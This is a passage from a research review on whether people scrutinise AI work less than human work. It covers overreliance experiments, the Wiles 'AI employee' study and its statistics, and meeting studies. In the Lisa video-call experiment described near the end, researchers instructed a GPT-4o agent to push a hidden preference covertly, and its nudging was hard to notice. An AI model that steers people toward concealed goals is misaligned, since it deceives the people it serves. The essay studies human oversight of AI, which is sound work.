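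*Trust and reliance on AI* (2024) provides more direct evidence of overreliance. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck had people play a game for money. Knowing that advice came from an AI led players to follow it even when it contradicted both the information in front of them and their own judgment. This often cost them money and sometimes hurt other people. A student thesis, *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (2026), used a simplified version of the game. Participants received advice from ChatGPT in half the trials and from another participant in the other half, and how often they took the advice did not differ significantly between the two.

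Doctors reading chest X-rays seem to have followed bad advice whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. In *Do as AI say*, physicians examined X-rays with advice that was sometimes wrong. Human experts had written all of it, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the diagnoses significantly less accurate under either label. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but their doubts don't seem to have protected them from the mistakes in it. Physicians with less expertise in the task didn't show this difference in their ratings.

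A later experiment with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave doctors who weren't radiologists only correct advice. Their diagnoses were more accurate when they thought the advice came from an AI than from a human radiologist, although they rated its quality about the same. They challenged the AI less here too, but this helped because the advice was always correct. A doctor who accepts AI advice more readily will look like a better reviewer in experiments where the advice is correct and a worse one where it is wrong.

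Other comparisons have found little difference. In 2022 Vodrahalli and colleagues gave people identical advice and told them that it came from either a human or an AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reanalysed their data and found that people changed their answers in much the same way with either label. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), people who worked with an AI kept 74% of its text if they believed it was an AI and 77% if they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. But the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random. People who suspected an AI may have been more attentive, or their partner's text may have been worse, and either could hide an effect of the belief itself.

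### Why the results differ

Some of the experiments that found no effect may have missed a small one. Even with 677 teachers in the harsh case alone, the Greek experiment left a wide range of plausible effects, from 0.10 to 0.50 points. A much smaller experiment could easily find nothing even if people did treat the AI differently. Small experiments that do find a significant effect, on the other hand, often overestimate its size.

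The studies also compare the AI with different kinds of people. For the Greek teachers, it was a colleague, who presumably knew about as much as they did. For the doctors in the second X-ray experiment, it was a radiologist, who knew more than they did about X-rays. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated the overall quality of AI-written advice about half a standard deviation higher when it had an "Expert" label than when it had no label. This suggests that an AI would get less scrutiny than a peer and about as much as an expert, which only partly fits the results. The doctors did better with the AI label than with the radiologist label, and the players in the student thesis treated ChatGPT and an ordinary participant alike.

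Reviewers' stated opinions of an AI are a poor guide to whether they will correct it. The Greek teachers thought less of the algorithm but changed its harsh marks less, and the radiologists thought less of AI advice but were no less likely to be misled by its errors. People can also rate an AI more highly without following its advice more. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing, and it gave more facts and reasons, but talking to it rather than a person made no difference to their donations. An organisation whose staff say they are sceptical of AI therefore can't assume that they are checking its work.

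The kind of mistake may also matter, but people don't accept an AI's verdict just because it is harsh. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people decided whether statements were true with help from a lie-detection model. They followed an accurate model more than an inaccurate one, but tended to reject the model's confident judgments that somebody was lying, partly because they overestimated their own ability to spot lies. The researchers also suggest that people assume by default that others are honest, and that calling someone a liar has negative social consequences.

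People in the lie-detection experiment overruled a harsh AI when it was right, whereas the Greek teachers left a harsh AI's mistakes uncorrected. The lie-detection experiment had no human adviser, so people might have rejected a human's accusations just as often, or more. The tasks also differed, because leaving a 5 unchanged takes no effort and accuses nobody, while agreeing with the lie detector meant personally calling a stranger dishonest.

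## Does calling an AI an employee change how closely its work is checked?

In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, calling an AI an employee made no detectable difference, on average, to how well managers checked its work. The exception was managers whose firms already list AI agents on their organisation charts. Most headlines about the study describe this smaller group, which had fewer than 200 people.

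### Firms that already have AI employees

Wiles and colleagues first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in HR and finance. Of these, 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart, and 31% said its leaders presented AI as a teammate or employee. The respondents came from a professional expert network, so the percentages may not hold for firms in general.

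The researchers use "AI employee" to mean an AI agent with a standing role, which may include its own tasks, access to data or some authority to act. It often runs on the same software as an agent that one person operates. Their invented example, Heath Ledger, has a job title in accounts payable and gets monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to purchase orders, writes a short approval memo and can schedule a payment, but a human manager has to sign before any money is sent.

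Some of the managers they interviewed described real agents in similar terms. A logistics executive called one "technically an equivalent peer on your team", with a job description and performance targets. (The researchers' draft gives this agent the pseudonym Orion, but The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) has nearly the same quotation about an agent called Scout.) In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass quotes another manager whose colleagues respond to errors by asking why "Kevin", their AI agent, made a mistake. A third manager pointed out that nobody would give an AI a bad performance review or withhold its bonus, but still blamed the technology, not the human, for its mistakes.

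A firm can describe AI as both a teammate and a tool. At firms with AI agents on the organisation chart, 51% of managers said their firm framed AI as a teammate and 76% said it framed AI as a tool. At other firms, the figures were 24% and 56%. The experiment gave each manager only one description, but many of them hear both at work.

### How the researchers scored the checking

About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers returned to check the five flawed documents, and 813 of them passed an attention check. Of those, 261 had read about the AI tool, 278 about the human employee (Alex), and 274 about the AI employee (ALEX-3).

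The main score was F1, which combines recall (the catch rate) with precision:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors, and a manager flags 12 items, 8 of which are errors. Recall is 8/20, or 0.40, and precision is 8/12, or 0.67. F1 is 0.50, slightly below their simple average of 0.53.

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a manager can't get a high score by flagging everything. If a manager flags all 100 lines in the documents, recall is 1 but precision is only 0.20. The ordinary average would be 0.60, while F1 is 0.33.

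Managers in the tool group had an average precision of 0.71, recall of 0.41 and F1 of 0.48. Most of what they flagged was an error, but they missed more than half of the errors in the documents.

### The average result and the exception

The table compares ALEX-3 with the AI tool. The figures in brackets are the averages for managers who read about the tool.

| Effect of the ALEX-3 label | All managers | Firms without AI on the chart | Firms with AI on the chart |
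|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | −0.004 (0.48) | +0.015 (0.49) | −0.069 (0.44) |
| Asked for another review when it could cost them | +3 points (46%) | −3 points (45%) | +22 points (50%) |
| Responsibility managers gave themselves | −2 points (59%) | +1 point (62%) | −9 points (51%) |
| Responsibility managers gave the AI | +3 points (14%) | +2 points (12%) | +8 points (19%) |

Across all managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The 95% interval for its effect on F1 runs from about −0.04 to 0.03, so the label is unlikely to have lowered the average score by more than about 9%. This null result is fairly informative, but some managers had forgotten what they read, which would make any real effect look smaller. About a quarter of those in the tool and human groups later gave the wrong answer when asked who had drafted the documents, compared with about one in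 nine in the ALEX-3 group.

In the experiment, the ALEX-3 label also didn't raise the share of participants who wanted to adopt AI tools at work, which was already about 89% in the tool group. Companies that give AI agents human traits hope employees will accept them more readily, according to Fortune (2026). The label did make managers more comfortable with the idea of managing an AI employee, by about 11 percentage points.

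At firms that list AI agents, F1 fell by 0.069 from 0.44, or 16%. Recall, the share of errors that managers found, fell from 0.37 to 0.30, which means finding about six of every 20 errors instead of seven or eight. In a later version of the paper, Wiles and colleagues report a 17% fall in errors detected and the same shifts in requests for review and in responsibility.

These managers found fewer errors, and their precision (the share of flagged items that were real errors) also fell, by 0.077 from 0.70. This looks more like careless reading than greater trust in ALEX-3, though the precision estimate is noisy. Managers who only trusted ALEX-3 more would need stronger evidence before objecting, so they would flag fewer items but be right about a larger share of them.

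### ALEX-3 against Alex

The comparison with Alex matters more than the one with the tool for judging whether people challenge an AI less than a human colleague. Across all managers, the average F1 scores in that comparison were nearly identical, about 0.002 apart.

Wiles and colleagues conclude that managers at firms with AI on the org chart checked ALEX-3's work less well than Alex's. An appendix to the March 2026 draft tests this by making Alex the reference group. The ALEX-3 label again reduces F1 more at these firms than elsewhere, by 0.084, and again produces more requests for review, by 25 percentage points.

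But these numbers must match the ones the draft reports for the comparison with the tool, because of how the statistical model is set up. It allows managers at chart-listing firms to score differently from other managers, but assumes that this difference is the same for the tool and for Alex. Only ALEX-3's group can have a different one. Changing the reference group only rewrites the same model, so the appendix adds no new evidence.

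The draft also plots a version in which Alex's group can depart from the pattern. In that version, managers at chart-listing firms scored 0.052 higher with Alex than with the tool and asked for another review 14 points less often. This version has the opposite flaw. It pools the tool and ALEX-3 groups to set the baseline for these firms, so ALEX-3's low scores pull the baseline down and make Alex's scores look better. A model that let all three groups differ would settle the question, but the draft doesn't report one.

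ALEX-3 plausibly got less scrutiny than Alex at these firms, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Krass goes too far in writing that managers inspected work most carefully when they thought a human had done it, because over the whole sample, managers who read about Alex did no better than those who read about the tool.

### How much weight the exception can bear

The experiment randomly assigned which author each manager read about, so it's reasonable to compare the labels within firms that have AI on the chart. But because it didn't randomly assign managers to firms, it can't show that putting an AI on the chart makes managers less careful with it.

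Among managers at firms that list AI on their organisation charts, 31% worked for organisations with more than 10,000 people, compared with 17% of other managers. They were also more junior, with 43% holding the rank of manager rather than director or executive, compared with 30% elsewhere. Wiles and colleagues checked whether daily AI use, technology industry employment or large firm size could explain the result, and none of these produced the same pattern. They didn't report the same check for seniority.

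The sample from such firms is also small, at about 187 people, or roughly 62 per label, if they made up 23% of the final sample. The label's effect on F1 differed between the two kinds of firm by 0.084, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.16, so the true difference could be trivial or nearly twice the estimate. The result for requests is firmer, with an interval from about 8 to 42 percentage points. The result for responsibility is the weakest of the three, since the difference between the two kinds of firm isn't statistically significant at the 5% level.

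Testing many subgroups makes chance findings more likely. The draft splits the managers in four ways and reports four main outcomes for each split. In 16 tests, about one should pass the 5% threshold by chance, and two did (F1 and requests for review, both in the split by organisation chart). The experiment's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the three labels and the outcomes but not this split. The full analysis plan is not public. The researchers did have a reason to test this split, since "AI employee" may sound like a gimmick to a manager who has never had one.

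Much of the publicity doesn't mention that the 18% fall in errors found comes from a subgroup, or that the study found no effect on average. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, which summarises a *Harvard Business Review* article by Wiles and four people at the Boston Consulting Group, reports the fall without either qualification. BCG's *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) does the same. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* opens with the general claim but later explains that the label barely affected most managers.

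The choice between 16%, 17% and 18% matters much less than that omission. The 16% in the March draft is the fall in F1, although the abstract calls it a fall in "error catching". Recall alone fell by about 19%, so some of the disagreement over the figure may come from people using different measures.

### Is asking for a second review a failure to check?

Asking for a second reviewer is also a way of challenging ALEX-3, and it was the right decision for most managers at chart-listing firms. They typically caught 30% or 37% of the errors, and anyone who missed more than half would be rewarded for asking. At these firms, managers' decisions about whether to ask matched their actual performance about 17 percentage points more often with ALEX-3 than with the tool.

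Would the extra reviews make up for the weaker checking? Wiles and colleagues didn't observe any second reviews, but their figures allow a rough calculation. If the first reviewer catches a share *r* of the errors, asks for help with probability *q*, and the second reviewer catches a share *s* of whatever is left, then

total share caught = *r* + (1 − *r*)*qs*.

With the tool label, *r* is 0.37 and *q* is 0.50, so the total is 0.37 + 0.315*s*. With ALEX-3, *r* is 0.30 and *q* is 0.72, so the total is 0.30 + 0.504*s*. The two totals are equal, at 49%, when *s* is about 0.37, so a second reviewer about as good as the first would make up the whole loss.

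This assumes managers ask for a second review regardless of how well they did, and that the remaining errors are no harder to find. A real second reviewer might do worse, because the easy errors are gone and someone has already looked. The organisation also pays for second reviews at a rate of 72 per 100 instead of 50. Still, the fact that managers caught fewer errors doesn't by itself mean that more errors got through.

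Wiles and colleagues take a less charitable view in the later version, comparing the behaviour to hot potato, the children's game in which players pass an object on before they get stuck with it. They write that a request for another review "creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone", which can protect the manager whether or not the review improves the budget.

### Whose mistake is it?

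In an interview with HCAMag, Wiles attributes the effect to whom people hold responsible for errors. She compares an AI tool to a spreadsheet. People see an error they make in a spreadsheet as their own, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might start to believe that Steve had made the error. She also suggests that managers assume their organisation wouldn't have assigned them a bad AI employee.

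Managers at firms that list AI on their org charts assigned themselves about nine points less responsibility when the AI was labeled ALEX-3, and assigned most of the difference to the AI. They weren't noticeably more confident about signing off, so a higher opinion of the documents doesn't seem to explain why they checked less.

It is less clear that the shift in responsibility caused the weaker checking. The researchers asked about responsibility after the task, so managers who had skimmed the documents might have blamed ALEX-3 to excuse their own lack of care. Shifting responsibility to others also evidently isn't enough on its own to weaken checking. Managers who read about the human, Alex, gave their team 12 points more responsibility than those who read about the tool, yet they found just as many errors.

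Other experiments have found that people take *more* responsibility when they work with an AI. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine a two-member team that processed bank loans and made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The story didn't show which member was at fault. Some participants read that the human's teammate was an AI, and others that it was another human.

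In the first experiment, 302 people rated their own responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100. They gave themselves an average of 47.81 with an AI teammate and 40.81 with a human one. Three further experiments, with a total of about 1,500 people, found gaps of between 9 and 14 points. The gap appeared whether people judged themselves or somebody else, so it isn't just politeness or modesty. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the gap to autonomy. People saw the AI as less free to choose what it did, so they saw the human as the one who could have acted differently.

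The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. The nine-point drop is from an AI tool to an AI employee, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one. A person could feel most responsible with a tool, less with an AI employee and least with a human colleague.

Across the whole sample, the managers' answers roughly follow that order. They gave themselves 59 points of responsibility with the tool, 58 with ALEX-3 and 56 with Alex, though these gaps could easily be chance. The two studies disagree mainly about firms with AI on the org chart, where managers took about six points less responsibility with ALEX-3 than with Alex. At other firms they took about four points more, as Nyilasy and colleagues would predict.

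Autonomy might explain even that disagreement. Managers who have seen AI agents with a job description and some authority to act may think of ALEX-3 as more able to choose, and therefore more to blame. This is a guess, because neither study varied how much authority the AI had.

The timing also differs. Nyilasy and colleagues' participants already knew that the team had done harm, whereas the managers were still looking for errors. A manager could skim ALEX-3's budget because it feels like ALEX-3's job, miss that the travel line counts the same conference twice, and still accept the blame when somebody else notices.

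### A human manner is different from a job

Research by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni suggests that the more an AI resembles a person, the more people will question it, although the earlier experiment could give the opposite impression. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four experiments she ran on whether people go along with AI agents that seem humanlike or robotic.

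In the first experiment, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The more humanlike they found the AI, the less they changed their answers to match it. The second used moral dilemmas, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges you, and people again liked the humanlike voice better but followed the robotic one more. In the third, a game in which two players can cooperate or betray each other, people became less cooperative over time with a humanlike agent but not with a robotic one. In the last, which used a simulated self-driving car, people didn't consistently obey either kind of agent.

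Scott-Sharoni attributes this to automation bias, since people tend to think of machines as more objective than humans. An AI that seems human may lose some of that advantage. This fits the experiments in the previous section, in which people accepted more from a partner they believed was an AI. However, Georgia Tech's account doesn't separate good advice from bad. The trivia result is also a correlation with people's own ratings, so something else about the participants could explain it.

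ALEX-3 was hardly humanlike, since it never spoke and its name sounds more like a machine's than a colleague's. It differed from the tool mainly in its position as a direct report who had been on the team for six months. AI teammates at work often have both a friendly voice and a place on the org chart, and these could therefore have opposite effects. The voice could make people more willing to disagree, while the position could make them feel that checking is someone else's job.

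Google tried that combination in an AI agent that more than 20 of its teams used over five months (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026, *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*). The agent had its own account, a deliberately friendly manner and access to team chats and documents, and it could file bug reports or schedule meetings without being asked. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams.

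The interviewees hadn't decided what the agent was or how to treat it, and they thought it should earn its independence gradually. This seems to conflict with Wiles's suggestion that managers assume an AI employee must be good because the organisation assigned it. But the Google teams had worked with their agent for months and seen it misread how they worked, while the managers had only read one paragraph about ALEX-3. Qadri and colleagues also didn't count how many of the agent's errors people caught, and the Greek teachers' low opinion of their algorithm hadn't made them any better at correcting it.

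## What happens to disagreement when an AI takes part in a meeting?

In live discussions, people seem to respond less to an AI's ideas than to a human's, but it isn't clear that they challenge the AI less. Most researchers have measured things related to challenge, such as whether people take up an idea or feel safe speaking up, rather than challenge itself. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) did record people disagreeing with an AI, but they had no human in the AI's role for comparison.

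In a meeting, unlike when someone checks a document, the AI can reply, and the other people watching can join in on either side.

### Whose ideas get a response?

*Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (Choi and Nixon, 2026) offers the most direct comparison. It analysed text chats from 37 teams of three people and 37 teams of two people plus an AI running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each team imagined an emergency landing on the moon and had 20 minutes to rank salvaged items by how much they would help the crew survive.

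Choi and Nixon scored how teammates responded to each message in three ways. The first is idea uptake, which uses software that turns a message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that it can calculate how similar two messages are:

idea uptake = *U* − *B*.

Here *U* is the message's average similarity to those of the next four messages that teammates wrote, and *B* is its average similarity to teammates' messages from other parts of the chat. Subtracting *B* corrects for the fact that any two messages will have some similarity because everyone is discussing the same items. If a message about matches has a *U* of 0.5 and a *B* of 0.4, its idea uptake is 0.1.

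The second score, endorsement uptake, counts phrases such as "good point" or "I agree" in the next three messages. An endorsement counts for 1 in the first message, 0.7 in the second and 0.49 in the third. A suggestion that gets "good idea" in the first message and "I agree" in the third scores 1.49. The third score, politeness uptake, measures whether teammates reply to polite wording with similar wording.

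| Average score in teams with an AI | Humans' messages | AI's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Idea uptake | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Endorsement uptake | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Politeness uptake | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Humans' messages got about twice as much idea uptake and more than three times as much endorsement as the AI's. The difference in politeness could be due to chance.

Choi and Nixon suggest that people often accept an AI's ideas without much discussion, whereas they follow up on a human's. That would mean they challenge the AI less. But people may instead have ignored its ideas, which would also lead to little discussion. Comparing the AI's suggestions with the team's final ranking would help show whether people accepted or ignored them, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

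The scores also don't separate agreement from objection. Choi and Nixon tested them on simulated chats in which teammates were supposed to disregard one speaker's ideas, and neither idea uptake nor endorsement uptake identified that speaker. This was partly because teammates said "yeah" constantly, and partly because they often rejected an idea by repeating it, as in "Idea A doesn't matter", which the software counts as uptake.

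If openly rejecting an idea raises its uptake score, the AI's low score suggests that people weren't arguing with its ideas much either. But the AI's writing style might explain part of the gap. It wrote nearly four times as many words as a human. A long message that mentions half the items on the list will resemble much of the chat, which raises *B* and lowers the score regardless of how people respond.

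The endorsement gap also includes endorsements given by the AI. In these teams, both the AI and the other person could endorse a human's message, but only the two humans could endorse the AI's. The AI praised its teammates often, so some of the 0.84 came from the AI. A fair comparison would count only endorsements from humans. Some gap would probably remain, since Choi and Nixon say that participants rarely endorsed the AI in return.

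### The AI talks most, and people respond to each other less

In July 2026, Nia Nixon and colleagues released *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, a study of how an AI affects conversation among its human teammates. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), 80 undergraduates had about 18 minutes to decide by text chat whether to send rescuers to a climber stranded near a summit as a storm approached. Midway through, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings. Sixteen teams had two students and an AI called "Clever Lamarr", and 17 had three students.

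The researchers used group communication analysis, which also compares the meanings of messages but follows each person through the whole conversation. It produces six measures.

| Measure | What it captures | The AI compared with its student teammates | Students with an AI compared with students without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | How much someone contributes | Highest in all 16 teams | Lower |
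| Internal cohesion | How closely someone's messages match their own earlier ones | Highest or joint highest in 14 of 16 teams | No clear difference |
| Responsivity | How much someone picks up on teammates' messages | No clear difference | 0.065 against 0.098 |
| Social impact | How much teammates pick up on someone's messages | No clear difference | 0.068 against 0.099 |
| Newness | How much new information someone adds | Lower | No clear difference |
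| Communication density | How much meaning someone packs into each message | Lower | No clear difference |

The AI talked the most and added the least new information. Students in its teams scored about a third lower on responsivity than students in all-human teams, and SmarterArticles describes them as picking up on each other's ideas less. They also felt that members had a less equal say and reported a lower sense of belonging (4.58 against 5.27), though the difference in belonging only just reached the study's threshold for significance. The more an AI dominated the chat, the less valued its teammates felt (a correlation of −0.52 across the 16 teams). The researchers found no sign that the gap between the two kinds of team grew during the session, so it seems to have been there from the start.

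None of this shows that the students challenged the AI less. If someone writes "send the helicopter now", the replies "yes, send the helicopter" and "no, a helicopter can't fly in this storm" both count as responsive, because both pick up on the message. The students might also have responded to each other less because they were busy arguing with the AI.

Less discussion between humans could still lead to less challenge. When only one member knows the fact that exposes an error, as in the hidden-profile experiments, that member has to mention it and the others have to pick up on it. A talkative AI might make the others less likely to pick up on it.

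The teams with an AI also had only two humans, so each had fewer people to respond to. But replacing a human with an AI doesn't always lower responsivity. Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Room or Lead the Room*, used the same analysis on 74 teams, apparently the same ones that Choi and Nixon studied. Students who worked with an AI had a responsivity of 0.092, against 0.08 for those in all-human teams, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI was wordy and repetitive in that study too. The two studies used different tasks and different AI models, and either difference could explain why only one found a drop.

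Graffius (2026) argues in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* that the July result applies to one talkative AI persona, not to AI teammates in general. The AI ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight Google model, with a limit of 50 tokens (a few dozen words) per message. The teams with an AI also included only three men.

In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), the AI also spoke more often and for longer than its human teammates, and mixed teams communicated less than all-human ones. But developers can change how much an AI talks. In a later study, Nixon's group used software to limit the AI to about 30% of the turns.

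### At the table, at the side or in a private room

Johnson and colleagues tested whether an AI's place in a video call affects how people deal with it. They recruited 16 students and 20 professionals, in 18 pairs of friends, colleagues or partners. Each pair had three discussions of about 12 to 15 minutes with Lisa, a GPT-4o agent with a voice and a cartoon face.

Everyone started with an assigned preference, including Lisa, although the pairs didn't know that. In one discussion, they had to set priorities for the first school on Mars. One person strongly favoured science labs and the other leaned towards gyms and mental health spaces. Lisa's instructions were to nudge them both towards cultural and creative spaces.

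Each pair tried three layouts, one per discussion. In the first, Lisa appeared at a virtual table with them and could speak at any time. In the second, Lisa stayed at the edge of the screen and could only raise a hand until one of them invited it to the table, and either person could send it back. In the third, Lisa was absent from the main call, but each person could visit it alone in a private room.

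The researchers coded what people did each time they spoke, such as suggesting something or disagreeing. People disagreed with Lisa, the AI, more often when it was at the table or the side than when they met it in private. The person with the stronger preference usually objected first, which encouraged the other to question Lisa too. One participant said Lisa wasn't on an equal footing, so "I don't have to placate her".

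But the pairs felt obliged to include Lisa. They invited it to speak when the conversation lulled, and asked it for a "sanity check" even when they already agreed with each other. Each invitation gave Lisa another chance to argue for its own position. Some participants also softened their objections because their human partner was listening, and one attributed this to being "afraid of the judgment of other humans".

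Pairs could send Lisa away, but most noticed its raised hand, invited it in out of curiosity, and then let it stay for the rest of the discussion. Sending it out could mean negotiating with a partner who wanted it to stay ("Why'd you kick her out?"). Some people with strong preferences even argued with Lisa at length to persuade it after the pair had reached agreement.

People rarely argued with Lisa in the private rooms. If they disagreed, they left. They usually came with a specific question and accepted an answer that seemed relevant and supported their view, so Lisa's nudging was hard to notice. One person helping to plan a course on global citizenship asked whether cooking together could create a sense of kinship. Lisa praised the idea and suggested that students trace where each ingredient came from. The suggestion served Lisa's assigned goal of teaching students to see humanity as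 one interconnected system, but it didn't answer the question. Another pair had agreed to focus on cultural experiences but came back from their private rooms talking about trade.

Private rooms also let people choose which parts of Lisa's advice to pass on. This protected the group from some of Lisa's influence, but participants tended to report whatever supported their own side. If a manager checks the travel figure alone with ALEX-3 and tells the meeting that it's fine, colleagues similarly can't question ALEX-3's explanation because they haven't heard it.

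In questionnaires, participants with strong preferences said they watched more for Lisa's errors when it started at the side than when they met it in private. Those with flexible preferences reported no clear difference. Participants' ratings of Lisa's influence on the final decision didn't clearly differ between the layouts. The private rooms may therefore have made persuasion harder to notice without making it more effective.

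Johnson and colleagues' experiment measured challenge more directly than the chat studies, but it can't show what share of an AI's errors people catch. Lisa promoted a preference rather than making a known set of errors, and questions like how to design a Mars school have no right answer, so some of the disagreement may have been justified and some not. The layouts also differed in more than Lisa's position, since Lisa couldn't hear the main conversation from the private rooms. No group had a human third member secretly pushing a preference, so we can't tell whether the pairs would have argued more or less with a person.

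People can also use an AI to settle arguments with each other. *Beyond Information Retrieval* (2026) reports on a six-week study of 201 fifth-grade students, some of whom had generative AI for their group work. Groups with AI did more to manage conflict than groups without it, but less planning and reasoning about solutions. They used facts and images from the AI to resolve disagreements. The AI may have helped students disagree productively with each other, but that doesn't mean they questioned the AI. Groups that rely on an AI to settle disagreements may be particularly unlikely to question it.

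### When people don't know that a teammate is an AI

An AI can change how safe people feel speaking up even when they don't recognise it as an AI. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) recruited 905 adults online and put them in 572 groups of three. Some groups were all human, while others included one or two AIs, and nobody knew that a teammate might be an AI. Each group chatted by text for ten minutes about a survival ranking, a moral dilemma involving a self-driving car, or a film plot.

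The researchers gave each AI one of two personas. A supportive AI encouraged people and looked for agreement, while a contrarian one questioned assumptions and argued for alternatives. Every member, human or AI, appeared under the name Kevin, Stuart or Bob.

Participants could barely tell which teammates were AIs. When asked afterwards, they correctly identified an AI 31% of the time and mistook a human for an AI 28% of the time.

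Groups of two people and a contrarian AI scored 0.67 standard deviations lower than all-human groups on psychological safety, the belief that a team is safe for taking interpersonal risks such as admitting a mistake. Two researchers, who rated the transcripts without knowing who was an AI, also scored the quality of these groups' discussions 0.86 standard deviations lower. With a supportive AI, discussion quality was 0.59 standard deviations higher than in all-human groups, and psychological safety didn't clearly differ.

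These figures appear to come from only one of the three tasks, although Yan and colleagues present them as general effects. Their statistical model lets the effect of an AI differ by task, and the degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent groups behind a comparison) are about what a single task would give. The discussion ratings also covered the whole group's chat, so a contrarian AI may have lowered the score with its own messages as well as by changing how people behaved.

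A contrarian AI may also have helped people think. On the survival task, which has an expert answer, people repeated the ranking alone after the discussion. Compared with people from all-human groups, those who had worked with another person and a contrarian AI improved by 0.85 standard deviations more, and those who had worked with two supportive AIs improved by 0.62 more. The first result fits Nemeth's argument that dissent makes people think more widely, but since people also improved more with supportive AIs, the AIs' knowledge of survival may have mattered more than their disagreement.

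On the psychological safety questionnaire, participants say whether members can "bring up problems and tough issues", so a low score suggests that people would hesitate to challenge anyone in the group. It doesn't show that they challenged anyone less, and Yan and colleagues don't report how many objections people raised. Because participants didn't know about the AIs, the results also can't show how people respond to a teammate they believe is an AI. A human told to be contrarian might have had the same effect.

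People's reactions to an AI persona can also change after the first meeting. In *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026), 17 student teams worked with an AI teammate in weekly sessions. In some teams the AI challenged quick agreement, while in the others a more inclusive AI invited quiet members to contribute and pointed out ideas the group had overlooked. Teams with the inclusive AI rated their collaboration lower than the other teams did at first, but higher by the end. These ratings combined three questions, one of them about whether members had addressed their disagreements.

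Students nevertheless rated the inclusive AI as less helpful in every session, so satisfaction with an AI is a poor guide to whether it improves the discussion. The study had only 48 students, and because it had no all-human teams, it can't show whether either AI was better than none. But it suggests caution about Yan and colleagues' results, which come from a single ten-minute chat between strangers.

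### How an AI's wording spreads

An AI can also influence a discussion through the words it uses. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) had 97 people answer customer complaints with help from ChatGPT, which gave some of them warm, empathetic drafts and others formal ones. Each person then discussed the task face to face with an interviewer who didn't know which drafts they had seen.

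On average, each utterance by a participant contained 3.00 words that their own version of ChatGPT had shown them. The same utterances shared an average of 2.79 words with what the other version had shown someone else. Most of the overlap therefore came from talking about the same task, and the AI's style added about one word for every five utterances.

In the second experiment, 69 people in 20 teams worked on a puzzle about cursed treasure chests over a video call. At fixed intervals, the teams heard recorded messages from an "AI-based" assistant. After the assistant used a term for a key part of the puzzle, teams' use of that term instead of their own rose about 6 percentage points more than otherwise expected.

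The assistant's voice seems to have mattered more than the quality of its advice. With a human-sounding voice, the rise was about 15 points when the hints were helpful and 11 points when they were useless or misleading. With a robotic voice, the rise was 6 points for helpful hints and essentially zero for unhelpful ones. These figures are rough because only five teams heard each version. In Scott-Sharoni's experiments, by contrast, people followed the robotic agent's answers more. People may copy the words of a humanlike AI more readily than they accept its answers.

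People can use an AI's word for something without agreeing with the AI, and Riedl and colleagues didn't measure whether people challenged it less. But a shared term could distract a team from the right question. If ALEX-3 calls the duplicate conference charge a "contingency" and everyone else does too, the team may discuss how large the contingency should be without asking why the charge is there. Trusting the AI less might not prevent this, since most people in the puzzle experiment didn't think the assistant was very capable, and their teams still picked up its terms.

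## Does the number of people or AIs in the group matter?

Whether the AIs agree matters more than how many there are. People often give up a right answer when a whole panel of AIs gives the same wrong one, but they keep it more often if even one AI dissents. Adding a second human checker doesn't reliably increase the share of errors caught. Few of these experiments included an all-human group, so most can't show whether people would have challenged human colleagues more.

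### From Asch's actors to robots

In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People working alone got 99% of these questions right. Asch then put each participant in a group with six to eight actors, who answered first and all gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. Participants repeated the wrong answer in 37% of those rounds, according to *Humans Conform to Robots* (Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues, 2018). Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in *The power of social influence* (2023) and found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when correct answers earned money.

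In 1955 Deutsch and Gerard distinguished informational influence, where people follow a group because it seems to know better, from normative influence, where they follow it to avoid embarrassment or disapproval. A manager who suspects that a budget counts a conference twice might keep quiet because three colleagues have approved it and presumably checked, or because holding everyone up would be awkward.

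Robots don't seem to exert much normative influence on adults. Asch's task isolates this kind of influence because anyone can see how long a line is, so a robot that gets it wrong adds pressure but no useful information. Two research teams replaced Asch's actors with robots and detected no conformity, although people in one of the studies did conform to human actors. In a third version, reported in *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), adults followed their human peers but resisted the robots.

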